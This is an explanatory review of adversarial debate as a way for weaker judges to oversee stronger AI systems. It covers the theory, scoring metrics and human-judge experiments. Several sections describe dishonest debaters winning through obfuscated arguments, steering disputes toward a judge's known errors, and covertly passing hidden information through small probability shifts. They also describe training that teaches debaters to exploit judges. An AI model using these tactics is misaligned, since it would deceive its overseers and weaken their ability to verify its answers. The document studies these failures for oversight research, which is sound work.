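# Judge characteristics and whether adversarial debate tracks truth

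## How adversarial debate works and how its success is measured

Adversarial debate is a procedure for finding out which of two answers to a question is correct. Two debaters, usually AI systems, argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than they do reads the arguments and picks one. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the procedure in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that outperform their supervisors. "Debate" can also mean a technique in which several models discuss a question and then vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes the two because the voting technique has no judge and is meant only to improve the group's answers.

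Developers train AI models partly on people's ratings of their output, and users decide whether to accept what a model tells them. Both practices assume that someone can tell a good answer from a bad one. Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experiments, which a reader who doesn't understand the science can't grade. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if raters cannot distinguish true output from false, training on their ratings will produce models that merely sound truthful. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a dependency trap in which people most want help from AI where reliable human judgement is scarce, but need that judgement to know whether the help is any good. Researchers call the search for a way out of this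 trap scalable oversight.

Adversarial debate is one possible way to help a judge assess an expert's claims. A second expert, who has every incentive to expose the first one's mistakes, should show the judge the decisive evidence. Whether the judge recognises that evidence has to be tested, and it depends a good deal on who the judge is.

### One session, step by step

Michael and colleagues ran their sessions with human debaters, and later studies borrowed much of their protocol. The judge starts with a question and two answers, one of which is correct. For example, the judge might have to decide how someone called Sara feels about a Chevrolet advertisement, a question from the reading test that many of these studies use. One debater would defend the correct answer, that she is sorry she reacted before watching the whole ad, and the other would defend the answer that she is frustrated at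 the ad's token treatment of a Mexican family. Both debaters have read the text, but the judge has not.

Before the debate starts, the judge writes down a probability for each answer. The debaters then write opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's. After that, the judge, the first debater and the second debater take turns. A debater gets 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 may be quotation, and the software highlights genuine quotations so that the judge knows they are real. The judge can ask questions or tell one side what it still has to prove, and updates the probabilities every turn. As a precaution, the judge sees neither speech until both are in, because the dishonest debater often takes longer to write. When the judge ends the session, the current probabilities become the verdict.

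In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) use language models as debaters and fix the length at three rounds. In their basic version the judge only reads the finished transcript, while in an interactive version the judge may comment after each round. Elasky and colleagues don't assign sides. One model proposes an answer, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and the judge decides whether the answer is right.

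### Why a study needs two comparisons

A judge who is 80% accurate after a debate may have been 80% accurate before it. So most studies also measure an unaided baseline, which is the accuracy of the same kind of judge given only the question and the two answers. This helps identify judges who already know the answer, including model judges whose training data contained the test questions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, instead ask each judge for an answer before and after the debate. This also shows whether each judge moved toward or away from the correct answer, which can't be seen by comparing separate groups of judges.

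The other comparison is consultancy, in which a single adviser, the consultant, argues for one answer and replies to the judge's questions. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard training method in which people's ratings become a model's reward. They assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time and double its length limits so that the judge gets as much text per round as in a debate. Consultancy also closely resembles ordinary use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the overseer of a deployed model is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

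A result is hard to interpret if debate is compared only with unaided judgment or only with consultancy. If judges do better with debate than unaided, any well-informed adviser might have helped them as much, even without an opponent. If they do better with debate than with consultancy, consultancy may have lowered their accuracy. Suppose judges score 70% alone, 60% with a consultant and 70% after a debate. A paper could truthfully report that debate beat consultancy by ten points, even though debate did not improve on the judges' unaided score.

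In consultancy, a coin flip decides which answer the adviser must defend. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, concede that this probably makes consultancy a weak baseline, since an adviser who must defend the wrong answer half the time is easy to beat. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, suggests letting the adviser choose its side, provided that developers train it to be as convincing as possible. Kenton and colleagues test a version without that training. But when the adviser chooses, a judge can accept every answer. If the adviser is right 75% of the time, that judge scores 75%. Recchia and colleagues argue that an oversight method should have to beat this kind of deference.

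### The ways a judge can be weaker

Studies of debate need a judge who is worse placed than the debaters, and there are several quite different ways to get one.

The simplest way to create a knowledge gap between the debaters and the judge is to withhold the source from the judge. In a hidden-text experiment, only the debaters can read the text, though the judge may be as clever as they are. A single well-chosen quotation can close this kind of gap.

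A gap in skill is harder to close than a gap in information. In a visible-problem experiment, the judge sees the same code or mathematics problem as the debaters but is less able to work out the answer. The debaters have no hidden information to reveal, so they can help only by pointing out an error or a step that the judge can check. Kenton and colleagues argue that skill gaps are closer to the long-run situation, in which AI systems would exceed people in reasoning and factual knowledge as well as in access to documents. Experimenters usually create the gap by pairing stronger debater models with a weaker judge.

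The length of a debate also affects how much of a hidden text the judge gets to see. With unlimited rounds, the debaters would eventually quote the whole story, and the judge would know as much as they do. Michael and colleagues therefore deduct a little from the judge's score for every extra round.

Some judges start with a mistaken belief rather than no opinion, so they have something to give up. Recchia and colleagues name two biases that are likely to matter in this case: confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that fits what one already believes, and automation bias, the habit of assuming that a machine's answer is correct and paying too little attention to evidence against it. Hidden-text experiments on obscure fiction provide almost no evidence about this case, because their judges have no opinion to begin with. In the study by Michael and colleagues, for example, the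 judge's opening probability lay between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates.

### The QuALITY questions

Much of the hidden-text evidence rests on one dataset, *QuALITY*. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) paid writers to read long texts, mostly science fiction stories and magazine articles of about 1,500 to 6,000 words, and to write four-option multiple-choice questions about them. Two groups of readers then tested every question. Five people read the question first, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and 5 more seconds to answer. Another three or five people read the whole text with no time limit.

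The researchers kept a question if a majority of the answers agreed on one option and most untimed readers found it unambiguous, which left 6,737 questions. The hard subset is the 3,360 that most hurried readers got wrong. When new readers answered a sample of the questions without a time limit, their majority vote was right on 89.1% of the hard questions and 97.0% of the easy ones.

Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both narrow this down further. They use hard questions about science fiction stories that all the untimed readers answered correctly, and they cut the four options to two, the correct one and the best distractor. These questions suit debate experiments because they have an answer key and a judge who has not read the obscure story has little basis for guessing the answer. But they are hard only for someone skimming the story. An ordinary reader given an hour gets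 them right. Success on them therefore shows that debate can convey information to a judge who lacks it, but not that it can help a judge who couldn't answer even after reading the text.

### Accuracy, calibration and truth advantage

Judge accuracy is the share of sessions in which the judge's final answer is correct. For consultancy, researchers average accuracy over sessions with an honest consultant and sessions with a dishonest one.

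Calibration is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches how often the judge is right. A well-calibrated judge who reports 70% confidence in each of a hundred sessions is right in about seventy of them. One common measure, expected calibration error, groups verdicts into bands of confidence (ten percentage points wide in the study by Michael and colleagues) and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. Calibration matters because a calibrated judge can set doubtful cases aside, while a confidently wrong judge gives no warning of the error. To encourage judges to report their true confidence, Michael and colleagues score them by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they assign to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Before any deduction, a judge at 50% scores −1, a judge who gives the right answer 90% scores about −0.15, and a judge who gives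 the wrong answer 90% scores about −3.3.

Truth advantage is how much more often a debater wins when defending the correct answer than when defending the wrong one. It is separate from persuasiveness, which is how often the debater wins at all, and which a researcher can measure without knowing any of the answers. Khan and colleagues put both on the Elo scale, the rating system from chess. Each debater gets an overall rating for persuasiveness, plus one rating for its performances on the correct side and another for the incorrect side. A gap between two ratings converts into a chance of winning:

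win probability = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

When a debater faces a copy of itself, the relevant gap is its rating when arguing the correct side minus its rating when arguing the incorrect side. The judge's accuracy is the probability that the correct side wins.

| Rating gap in favour of the correct side | Correct verdicts | Truth advantage, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 100 | 64% | 28 |
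| 200 | 76% | 52 |
| 346 | 88% | 76 |
| 400 | 91% | 82 |

The scale is linear in the logarithm of the odds, so equal steps in rating add less and less accuracy near the top. The first 100 points raise accuracy from 50% to 64%, but going from 346 to 446 raises it only from 88% to about 93%. The 10 and the 400 are chess conventions, and ratings are comparable only within the pool of players that produced them. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for a different contest, with the judge as one player and the debaters as the other, so a 200-point gap in that paper is not a 200-point truth advantage.

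### Where accuracy misleads

A judge can have high accuracy without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. If 80% of the proposed answers in a test are right, a judge who approves everything scores 80%. Elasky and colleagues therefore report macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on the right and the wrong answers and averages the two scores. The judge who approves everything gets 0.89 on the right answers, zero on the wrong ones, and 0.44 overall. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, use a correlation between verdicts and truth for much the same reason. Accuracy is mostly free of this problem when the judge chooses between two answers in random order, since always picking the first one yields 50%.

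Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that a judge can be accurate without providing any oversight, and balanced questions do not fix this. In their hypothetical protocol, OpenTrust, the model argues for whichever answer it chooses and the judge always believes it. One current model they tried chose the correct side of grade-school mathematics problems more than 90% of the time, so the judge would be over 90% accurate, but it would also believe any lie the model told.

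An alternative metric, the agent score difference, measures the model's incentive to be honest. The model defends the true answer in one run of the protocol and the false answer in another, and each time the judge assigns a probability to the answer the model defends. The agent score difference is the natural logarithm of the first probability minus that of the second. If the judge assigns 0.8 in the honest run and 0.6 in the dishonest one, the difference is about 0.29, a small reward for honesty. Under OpenTrust, both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero.

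In a debate between identical debaters who write simultaneously, the judge reads the same transcript whichever of them is honest, so a judge who gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 gives the false one 0.2. The difference in natural log probability is then about 1.39, equivalent to an Elo gap of 241 points. For this kind of debate, the new measure and the old ones carry the same information. They carry different information for consultancy, where a judge can be inclined to believe the adviser whichever side it takes.

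For their own experiment, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues replaced the logarithms with a score equal to twice the difference between the two probabilities. On 100 mathematics questions with one model as judge, debate scored about 1.4, the unaided judge 1.24 and consultancy between 0.28 and 0.37. The test was small and debate's lead over the unaided judge was modest, but because the unaided judge also beat consultancy, the result suggests that beating consultancy alone is weak evidence that debate helps.

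The measure has its own weaknesses. It relies on models lying competently when prompted to, and models trained to be honest may do this poorly. It is also an average, so it can look good even if a few lies get past the judge every time. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst cases as well, since a single piece of vulnerable code that the judge misses could do serious damage.

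## What theory requires of a judge

The theoretical case for adversarial debate rests on the claim, made in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, a debater who wants to win does best by telling the truth as convincingly as possible, and training debaters to win also trains them to be honest. The paper treats this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

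"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped the debate early might have forgotten about the passport or not known about the faster service. So the debate should end when one debater gives up trying to change the judge's mind, which may be well after the judge first feels sure.

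Each reply in this debate answers the one before it, so the debate follows a single path through a huge tree of possible arguments without covering everything relevant to the two places. If both debaters are strong, the end of that path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur who watches two professionals play one game of Go can make a fair guess about which player is better, even without understanding the moves.

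### A judge who checks one number

Irving and colleagues study what a weak judge could decide in principle by replacing the person with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, the program can answer only fairly easy questions. If one debater can give it a solution to check, it can also decide problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify (the class NP). It can decide harder problems still if an opponent can reply, and the range grows with each further exchange. If both debaters play perfectly and the number of statements can grow polynomially with the question's length, the program can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. One such problem is perfect play in Go with a cap on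 the number of moves.

Counting primes shows how the method works. Suppose Alice says there are 7 primes below 16, when there are 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must split the range in half and give a count for each half, and Bob says which count is false. They repeat this on that half until one number is left.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the halves | True counts | Bob challenges |
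|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge confirms that each pair of counts adds up to the previous figure, then checks whether 15 is prime. It is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. If a total is false, at least one of its halves must also be false, so Bob can keep choosing a false half until Alice has made a false claim about a single number. If she had told the truth, Bob would have had no false half to challenge. For the numbers below 2^100 (more than 10^30 of them), the game takes 100 halvings and still ends with the judge checking whether one number is prime.

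The judge only needs to be able to add and to recognise a prime. Bob needs much more, because he has to know every time which half is false. Most of the later theory deals with Bob's difficulty and assumes that the judge will be right about 15.

### Human judgment as an oracle

In complexity theory, an oracle is a black box that answers any question in a single step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) and the papers that follow it represent human judgment as an oracle. The debaters argue about the result of a plan written in ordinary language, such as a plan for reviewing the research on a drug. Whenever the plan calls for a human opinion, the oracle answers yes or no.

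The 2018 argument let the honest debater simulate an exponential number of steps, which no real system could do. The 2023 protocols need only a polynomial number from the honest side, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. They also allow for opinions that vary, which they represent as an oracle that answers yes with some probability. Alice states that probability at each step, and Bob can stop the debate to dispute her figure. The judge then settles the dispute by asking the oracle the same question many times and averaging the answers. The drawback is that the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. For a large program, that would mean documenting how and why every part of the code works.

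The oracle is a highly idealized model of a person. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) note in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that its answers are assumed to be statistically independent, even when a question is repeated. The oracle also can't be wrong, because the correct answer to the large question is defined as whatever the plan produces when the oracle answers the small ones. If people reliably get a small question wrong, the theory treats their mistake as correct.

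### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which people played both debaters and the judge, largely on physics questions. Dishonest debaters avoided precise answers, or used an ambiguous phrase and later claimed whichever meaning suited them. The researchers dealt with ambiguity through cross-examination, in which a debater may question a saved copy of the opponent that doesn't know how the debate has gone since. But they had no remedy for an argument with a fatal error that neither debater can find.

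One example uses RSA-2048, a very large number used as a challenge in cryptography. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but finding its prime factors is extremely hard. A dishonest debater who claims it is prime picks some number X and argues that, apart from itself, RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these two claims is false but can't say which, since anyone who could reliably answer such questions could factor the number. The dishonest debater can also say that the honest side's proof contains a mistake somewhere, so the judge hears the same complaint from both sides.

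Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge for long, because the honest debater might convince the judge that factoring is much harder than checking the proof. They had no such answer for the physics questions, where they could always build a false argument that was hard to distinguish from a sound one. To build one, a debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, argues that the subclaim supports their answer, and repeats the process. After many repetitions, a debater with a wrong answer has many false assumptions to work from.

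Honest arguments also became long and fragile. Two honest argument trees each had about 30 points when less than half filled in, and at the ends of the branches the two sides were never further apart than about 100% against 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater there, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

A better judge would not have solved the problem, because almost every step in an obfuscated argument is correct, and even a careful judge who checks a few steps will usually find no error. Debate also needs debaters who can find the flaw, or rules that work even when they don't.

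### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) take the second route in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability. Alice must then choose a subclaim and say whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. If neither can find an error, Bob wins.

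In the RSA example, Bob could give each of the two claims a probability of one half. Alice would have to say which probability is too low, and she doesn't know. An honest prover whose subclaims were both true could challenge either probability and win.

The protocol guarantees that an honest prover always wins if she can break her claim into subclaims that she can solve and that form a stable argument. It also guarantees that an honest estimator, using about as much computation as the prover, wins on average against a dishonest prover, whether or not the argument is stable. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't have a large effect on the main claim. A chain of 100 steps is unstable if every step must hold. If each step is 99% likely and the errors are independent, the whole chain has only a 37% chance of being right. The estimator can defeat such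 an argument by lowering each probability slightly, even if the argument is true. The protocol rejects these arguments because it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones.

The original 2025 preprint defined the stability condition using conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three co-authors, Chen, Li and Xun, found the mistake, and the July 2026 revision instead uses the probability of each subclaim taken separately.

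*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob can now either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, which wins him the debate, or choose a subclaim to dispute.

Suppose a statistical assumption counts as justified if most of the 99 published papers on it are sound and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 papers are unsound or don't support the assumption. Bob has about a one in four chance of finding one of these by picking a paper at random, and eleven independent picks would find at least one about 96% of the time. But if Alice says that 50 papers support the assumption, a single error could overturn the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. He can object that her claim is too sensitive.

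Li and colleagues measure this by fractional block sensitivity, ρ. It is 4 in the first case, and Bob's chance of picking a false subclaim is at least 1/ρ. In a debate with d levels, his chance of picking a false subclaim at every level is at least 1/ρ^d, so he needs on the order of ρ^d attempts, times a logarithmic factor. With ρ = 4 and three levels, ρ^d is 64, whereas the full tree of papers and supporting claims would have 99³, or 970,299, endpoints.

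In Li and colleagues' protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does, and this guarantee holds for each question separately. By contrast, in prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, and his guarantee holds only on average over questions. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better while treating human judgment as a black box, so theorists will have to assume something about how people judge to get further.

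### How much the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how little a judge can read and still decide correctly, since human time is limited. Their measure, debate query complexity, is the smallest number of bits (ones or zeros) that the judge must inspect in the question and the transcript.

A form of cross-examination reduces the number of bits the judge must read. Alice writes out the result of every step of a computation, and Bob either accepts it or gives the position of one step that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that position and checks the step. If the computation is a circuit of simple logic gates, the position takes log₂(number of gates) bits, and the gate's output and two inputs take three more. The judge would read about 23 bits for a million gates and 33 for a billion. For any problem that debate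 can decide efficiently, the judge needs on the order of log n bits, where n is the length of the question in bits. When the answer depends on every bit of the question, no protocol can use fewer than about log n.

These counts are a poor guide to how many minutes a person would need. They leave out the length of the transcript and assume all-powerful debaters, so Bob always finds the error. Checking a logic gate only requires looking at a four-line table. Whether a clinical trial was sound is also a one-bit answer, but an expert could need a day to reach it. A person also has to read enough of the surrounding material to understand the question.

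In the 2023 protocol for variable opinions, as Holland and colleagues restate it, the judge settles a disputed probability by collecting 192 × d² × log₂ 100 independent answers. Here d is 150 times K, and K measures how strongly the final result responds to small shifts in the individual judgments. Even with K = 1, that comes to roughly 29 million answers. This number doesn't grow with the length of the computation, which is what matters for the proof, but no human judge could supply that many answers.

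### Random and systematic error

Real judges make mistakes, and how much those mistakes matter in a debate depends heavily on whether a judge makes the same one every time. Suppose a judge gets 10% of small questions wrong at random. With three independent votes, the majority is wrong if exactly two votes are wrong (3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027) or if all three are (0.001), so the error rate falls to 2.8%. Five votes bring it below 1%.

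Repetition like this would help in a protocol with many checks. If one failed check is enough to convict Alice, a judge with a 1% random error rate would wrongly convict an honest Alice in about 47% of debates with 64 checks. Three votes per check would cut that to about 2%.

Now suppose the judge is wrong about the same 10% of questions every time. Asking the judge three times gives the same wrong answer each time, and adding judges helps only if they don't share the mistake. The judge would be right 90% of the time if disputes landed on questions at random, but debaters choose where the dispute goes and can steer it to the questions the judge gets wrong.

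Suppose the judge in the prime-counting game can classify every number below 128 correctly except 91, which looks prime but is 7 × 13. There are 31 primes in the range. Alice says there are 32, and at every split she puts the extra prime in the half that contains 91. All her other counts are true, so Bob has to dispute that half each time, until only 91 is left and the judge rules that it is prime. If Alice is honest and says 31, a dishonest Bob can steer the dispute to 91 and win in the same way. The judge is right about over 99% of single numbers, but gives the wrong verdict every time a dishonest debater knows about the mistake and exploits it.

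Judge hacking is winning by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. A debater can do this without intending to deceive. Training rewards arguments that win, so a debater can learn to exploit errors that no one, including the developers, has identified. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) reports a related failure in models trained against their own verdicts without an answer key.

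If the rules allow it, Bob can make the obvious defence that 7 × 13 = 91. A systematic error therefore defeats the honest debater only if they can't correct it with some further step that the judge gets right. The rules prevented such a correction in one case from the 2018 experiment. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing a total of six pixels to the judge, an image classifier that saw nothing else of the image. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In debates the honest side won 88.9% of the time, even though Irving and colleagues counted an image as a win for the liar if any of the nine possible lies succeeded.

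With random pixels, the classifier's errors were scattered across the digits, but successful lies in debate were concentrated on 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9, probably because debaters could reveal only lit pixels. An honest debater therefore couldn't disprove an 8 by showing a dark pixel where an 8 would have a stroke. Debate made the judge much more accurate overall, but an opponent could deliberately produce the errors that remained.

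People also make systematic errors. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list several from the psychology of decision-making in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*: adding an irrelevant third option can change which of two options people prefer, an arbitrary number can pull their estimates towards it, and they often stop searching once they find an acceptable answer. Asking the same person again does not remove these errors. The theory does not establish how far debaters can exploit them in practice.

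### What a proof leaves open about people

Irving and colleagues raised much of this themselves. They argue that above some threshold of judging ability, practically the only limit is the debaters' own capacity, and that nobody knows whether people are above that threshold. One worry is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems believable. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may never get the judge to accept the premises he needs.

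Judges may also not understand what they are ruling on. In a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, the debaters might narrow their disagreement to one inference full of unfamiliar terms. A judge can sometimes check the logic without knowing the terms. For example, if every forgetful functor is unique and every left adjoint is unique, then the left adjoint of a particular forgetful functor is unique too. But a debater might include an invalid step that looks logical. A long debate could also be too much for a judge who can follow any three consecutive statements but not a hundred. The theorem still holds for such a judge, though the authors suspect that people restricted in this way would make more mistakes.

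Even a judge who always reaches the right verdict could be misled about something else. Holland and colleagues point out that a debater can usually win with many sets of accurate statements, and can choose among them for reasons unrelated to the question. In their model, the debater passes on information about a hidden variable by shifting its stated probabilities by amounts too small for the judge to penalise. This information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds while the verdict stays correct. The theorems about honest debate guarantee only the verdict, not what else the judge learns or how the debaters frame it.

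Some current plans for using debate list good human judgment as a separate requirement. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* requires "good human input" in addition to a solution to obfuscated arguments. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues name biased judgment, limited attention and lack of expertise among the main bottlenecks in supervising AI.

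People who have studied AI alignment for years also disagree about whether human institutions can achieve it. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records a 90-minute debate on the subject between Irving and the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. Yudkowsky expects the alignment of superhuman AI to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement, and the two then discussed scalable oversight in depth. The theorems can't settle their disagreement because they assume that human answers are already good enough.

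Irving and colleagues called for experiments with people for this reason in their 2018 paper, and Irving and Amanda Askell argued for them further in 2019 in *AI safety needs social scientists*. One obstacle was that the AI systems of the time were mostly weaker than people, so they couldn't play debaters who outthink the judge. Irving and colleagues suggested hiding information from the judge instead, as hidden-text experiments do.

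## Experiments in which the judge cannot read the source text

Much of the evidence that debate can lead a person to the right answer comes from two hidden-text experiments. Michael and colleagues used people as debaters in 2023, and Khan and colleagues used language models a few months later. Both took their questions from QuALITY, and the judges saw only the parts of the story that the debaters chose to quote. The AI debaters ran on GPT-4 and other models of that generation, which developers have long since replaced. The results about those debaters are now mostly of historical interest, but the results about human judges go out of date more slowly.

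### Debates between people

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, all employees of New York University at the time, who debated in some sessions and judged in others. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal argument. The researchers wanted skilled debaters as stand-ins for future AI systems that could argue well for a wrong answer. They used only questions that earlier readers had rated as needing more than a sentence or two of context, because a single quotation would probably settle the others.

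Between February and August 2023 the group completed 413 sessions, always with a person as judge.

| Who argued | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people (debate) | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| One person (consultancy) | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| Two copies of GPT-4 (debate) | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| One copy of GPT-4 (consultancy) | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

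The study had no unaided baseline, but almost all the judges started close to 50%, so guessing would have produced about that. The 84% score is a large gain over guessing and is not far below the researchers' estimate of the highest possible score, which was about 92.5% because some of the answer keys were doubtful. In one story, for example, the two doctors specialise in medicine and surgery, but the judge had to choose between "blood, brain" and "unknown".

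The ten-point lead over consultancy is much less certain. If the two methods were equally good, a difference at least that large would turn up about 4 times in 100 (p = 0.04). With samples of this size, the real gap could plausibly be between about zero and 20 points.

The conditions also differed in ways the researchers could not fully control. They developed consultancy only in June 2023 and added the AI debaters in July, and the pool of participants changed over time. By then the judges were well practised at judging debates but still learning how to question a consultant, which may have favoured debate. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between judges, the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.0487).

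When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate had no detectable advantage. One likely reason is that GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. Judges did worse when GPT-4 defended the right answer than when it defended the wrong one, reaching the correct verdict in 74% of those sessions. They had learned to ask GPT-4 to summarize the whole story or argue for the other answer, and its responses often revealed that it was defending the wrong answer. When it was defending the right answer, its responses were never as revealing, so judges were left in doubt.

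GPT-4 was also a poor debater. In its debates, 35% of the quoted text had appeared earlier in the session, compared with 3% in debates between people. Adding an opponent helps little when the adviser can hardly deceive anyone and the opponent argues badly, so the null result is weak evidence about debates between more capable systems.

### How an opponent changed one verdict

The researchers published transcripts of one question under all four conditions. In the story, a Russian spy called Pashkov sells small arms to two Cubans. The judge had to decide whether Pashkov wanted a scapegoat for his own plans (the correct answer) or wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans.

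In the debate between people, the dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that his side favours any disturbance near the United States. The judge's probability for the correct answer fell to 30%. The honest debater replied that this conversation comes before Pashkov betrays the Cubans, and quoted the passage where he drops their ammunition invoice on the front seat of a stolen car. After three rounds the judge was 99% sure of the correct answer.

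In the consultancy between people, the consultant defended the wrong answer for eleven turns. The judge asked what an opponent would quote, then asked for the first and last 500 characters of the story. The consultant admitted that the Cubans were arrested and included the line in which Pashkov pockets the invoice, but left out the line in which he plants it. The judge suspected that the consultant was hiding something, but still assigned a final probability of 60% to the wrong answer.

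The researchers chose these transcripts because they were striking, but the failure was common. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge could not get a dishonest consultant to reveal the key evidence.

A persistent judge could sometimes get the key evidence from a consultant who was arguing for the wrong answer. In another consultancy, the question was whether the main benefit of becoming a "changeling", a person with a surgically adapted body, was superhuman powers or a shorter prison sentence. The judge noticed gaps between the passages the consultant had quoted and asked for the missing text. It included a law that let convicts earn their freedom by working as changelings, and the judge settled on the shorter sentence, which was correct. In a debate, the opponent would have had a strong incentive to quote that law in the first round.

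### When a judge should stop

The scoring rule gives judges a guide to when they should end a session:

score = log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × (number of extra rounds)

If a calibrated judge is 99% sure and stops now, the expected score is 0.99 × log₂(0.99) + 0.01 × log₂(0.01), or about −0.08, before subtracting the penalty for rounds already used. A certain and correct verdict scores 0, so another round can add at most 0.08, and its penalty is 0.05. At 99.5%, another round can add at most 0.045, which is less than the penalty.

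| Judge's confidence | Expected score if the judge stops | Most that one more round could add, after its cost |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.88 | 0.83 |
| 90% | −0.47 | 0.42 |
| 99% | −0.08 | 0.03 |
| 99.5% | −0.045 | −0.005 |

Under this rule, a judge should continue until almost certain, or until the debaters seem to have nothing useful to add. Michael and colleagues chose 0.05 so that a judge who is 90% confident would benefit from another round that raised their confidence by only two percentage points.

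In practice, many judges stopped well before that. In 25% of the debates they got wrong, they stopped after a single round, and in another 8%, immediately after changing sides. One such debate was about whether a story's narrator, who has killed a man, was ruled entirely by cold logic or in conflict with himself. The honest debater quoted a line about a tear running down his cheek. The judge found this side's case weak, did not expect much from a second round, and ended the debate with 70% on the wrong answer. Another round would have lowered the judge's score by 0.05 and could have raised it by up to 0.88.

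A judge who stops after the opening statements has not seen either side answer the other. The researchers suspect that the effort of another round discouraged judges from continuing, a factor their formula left out. They paid judges by the hour and ranked them on a leaderboard, so a bad score affected a judge's ranking but not their pay. They propose requiring at least one more round after the first, and another whenever the judge changes sides.

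In early trials, debates ended when both debaters agreed to stop, without input from the judge. These debates also tended to end too soon, because honest debaters overestimated how convincing they had already been.

A judge who answers 50% at the start and leaves scores −1. In three of the four conditions, judges averaged less than that, even though they were right in 74% to 80% of sessions. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for most of the shortfall. Without it, they would still have scored only about −1, because a few confident mistakes cancelled out the benefit of many correct verdicts. Only debates between people left judges with probabilities that were better than answering 50%.

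### What went wrong in the lost debates

Michael and colleagues read every human debate in which the judge chose the wrong answer. They labelled the causes of each mistake, often finding more than one. The approximate counts below assume a total of 24 debates, which fits the percentages they report.

| What the judge did | Share of lost debates | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a clear argument from the honest debater | 38% | 9 |
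| Followed a false intuition that the dishonest debater encouraged | 29% | 7 |
| Stopped after one round | 25% | 6 |
| Misread the question | 17% | 4 |
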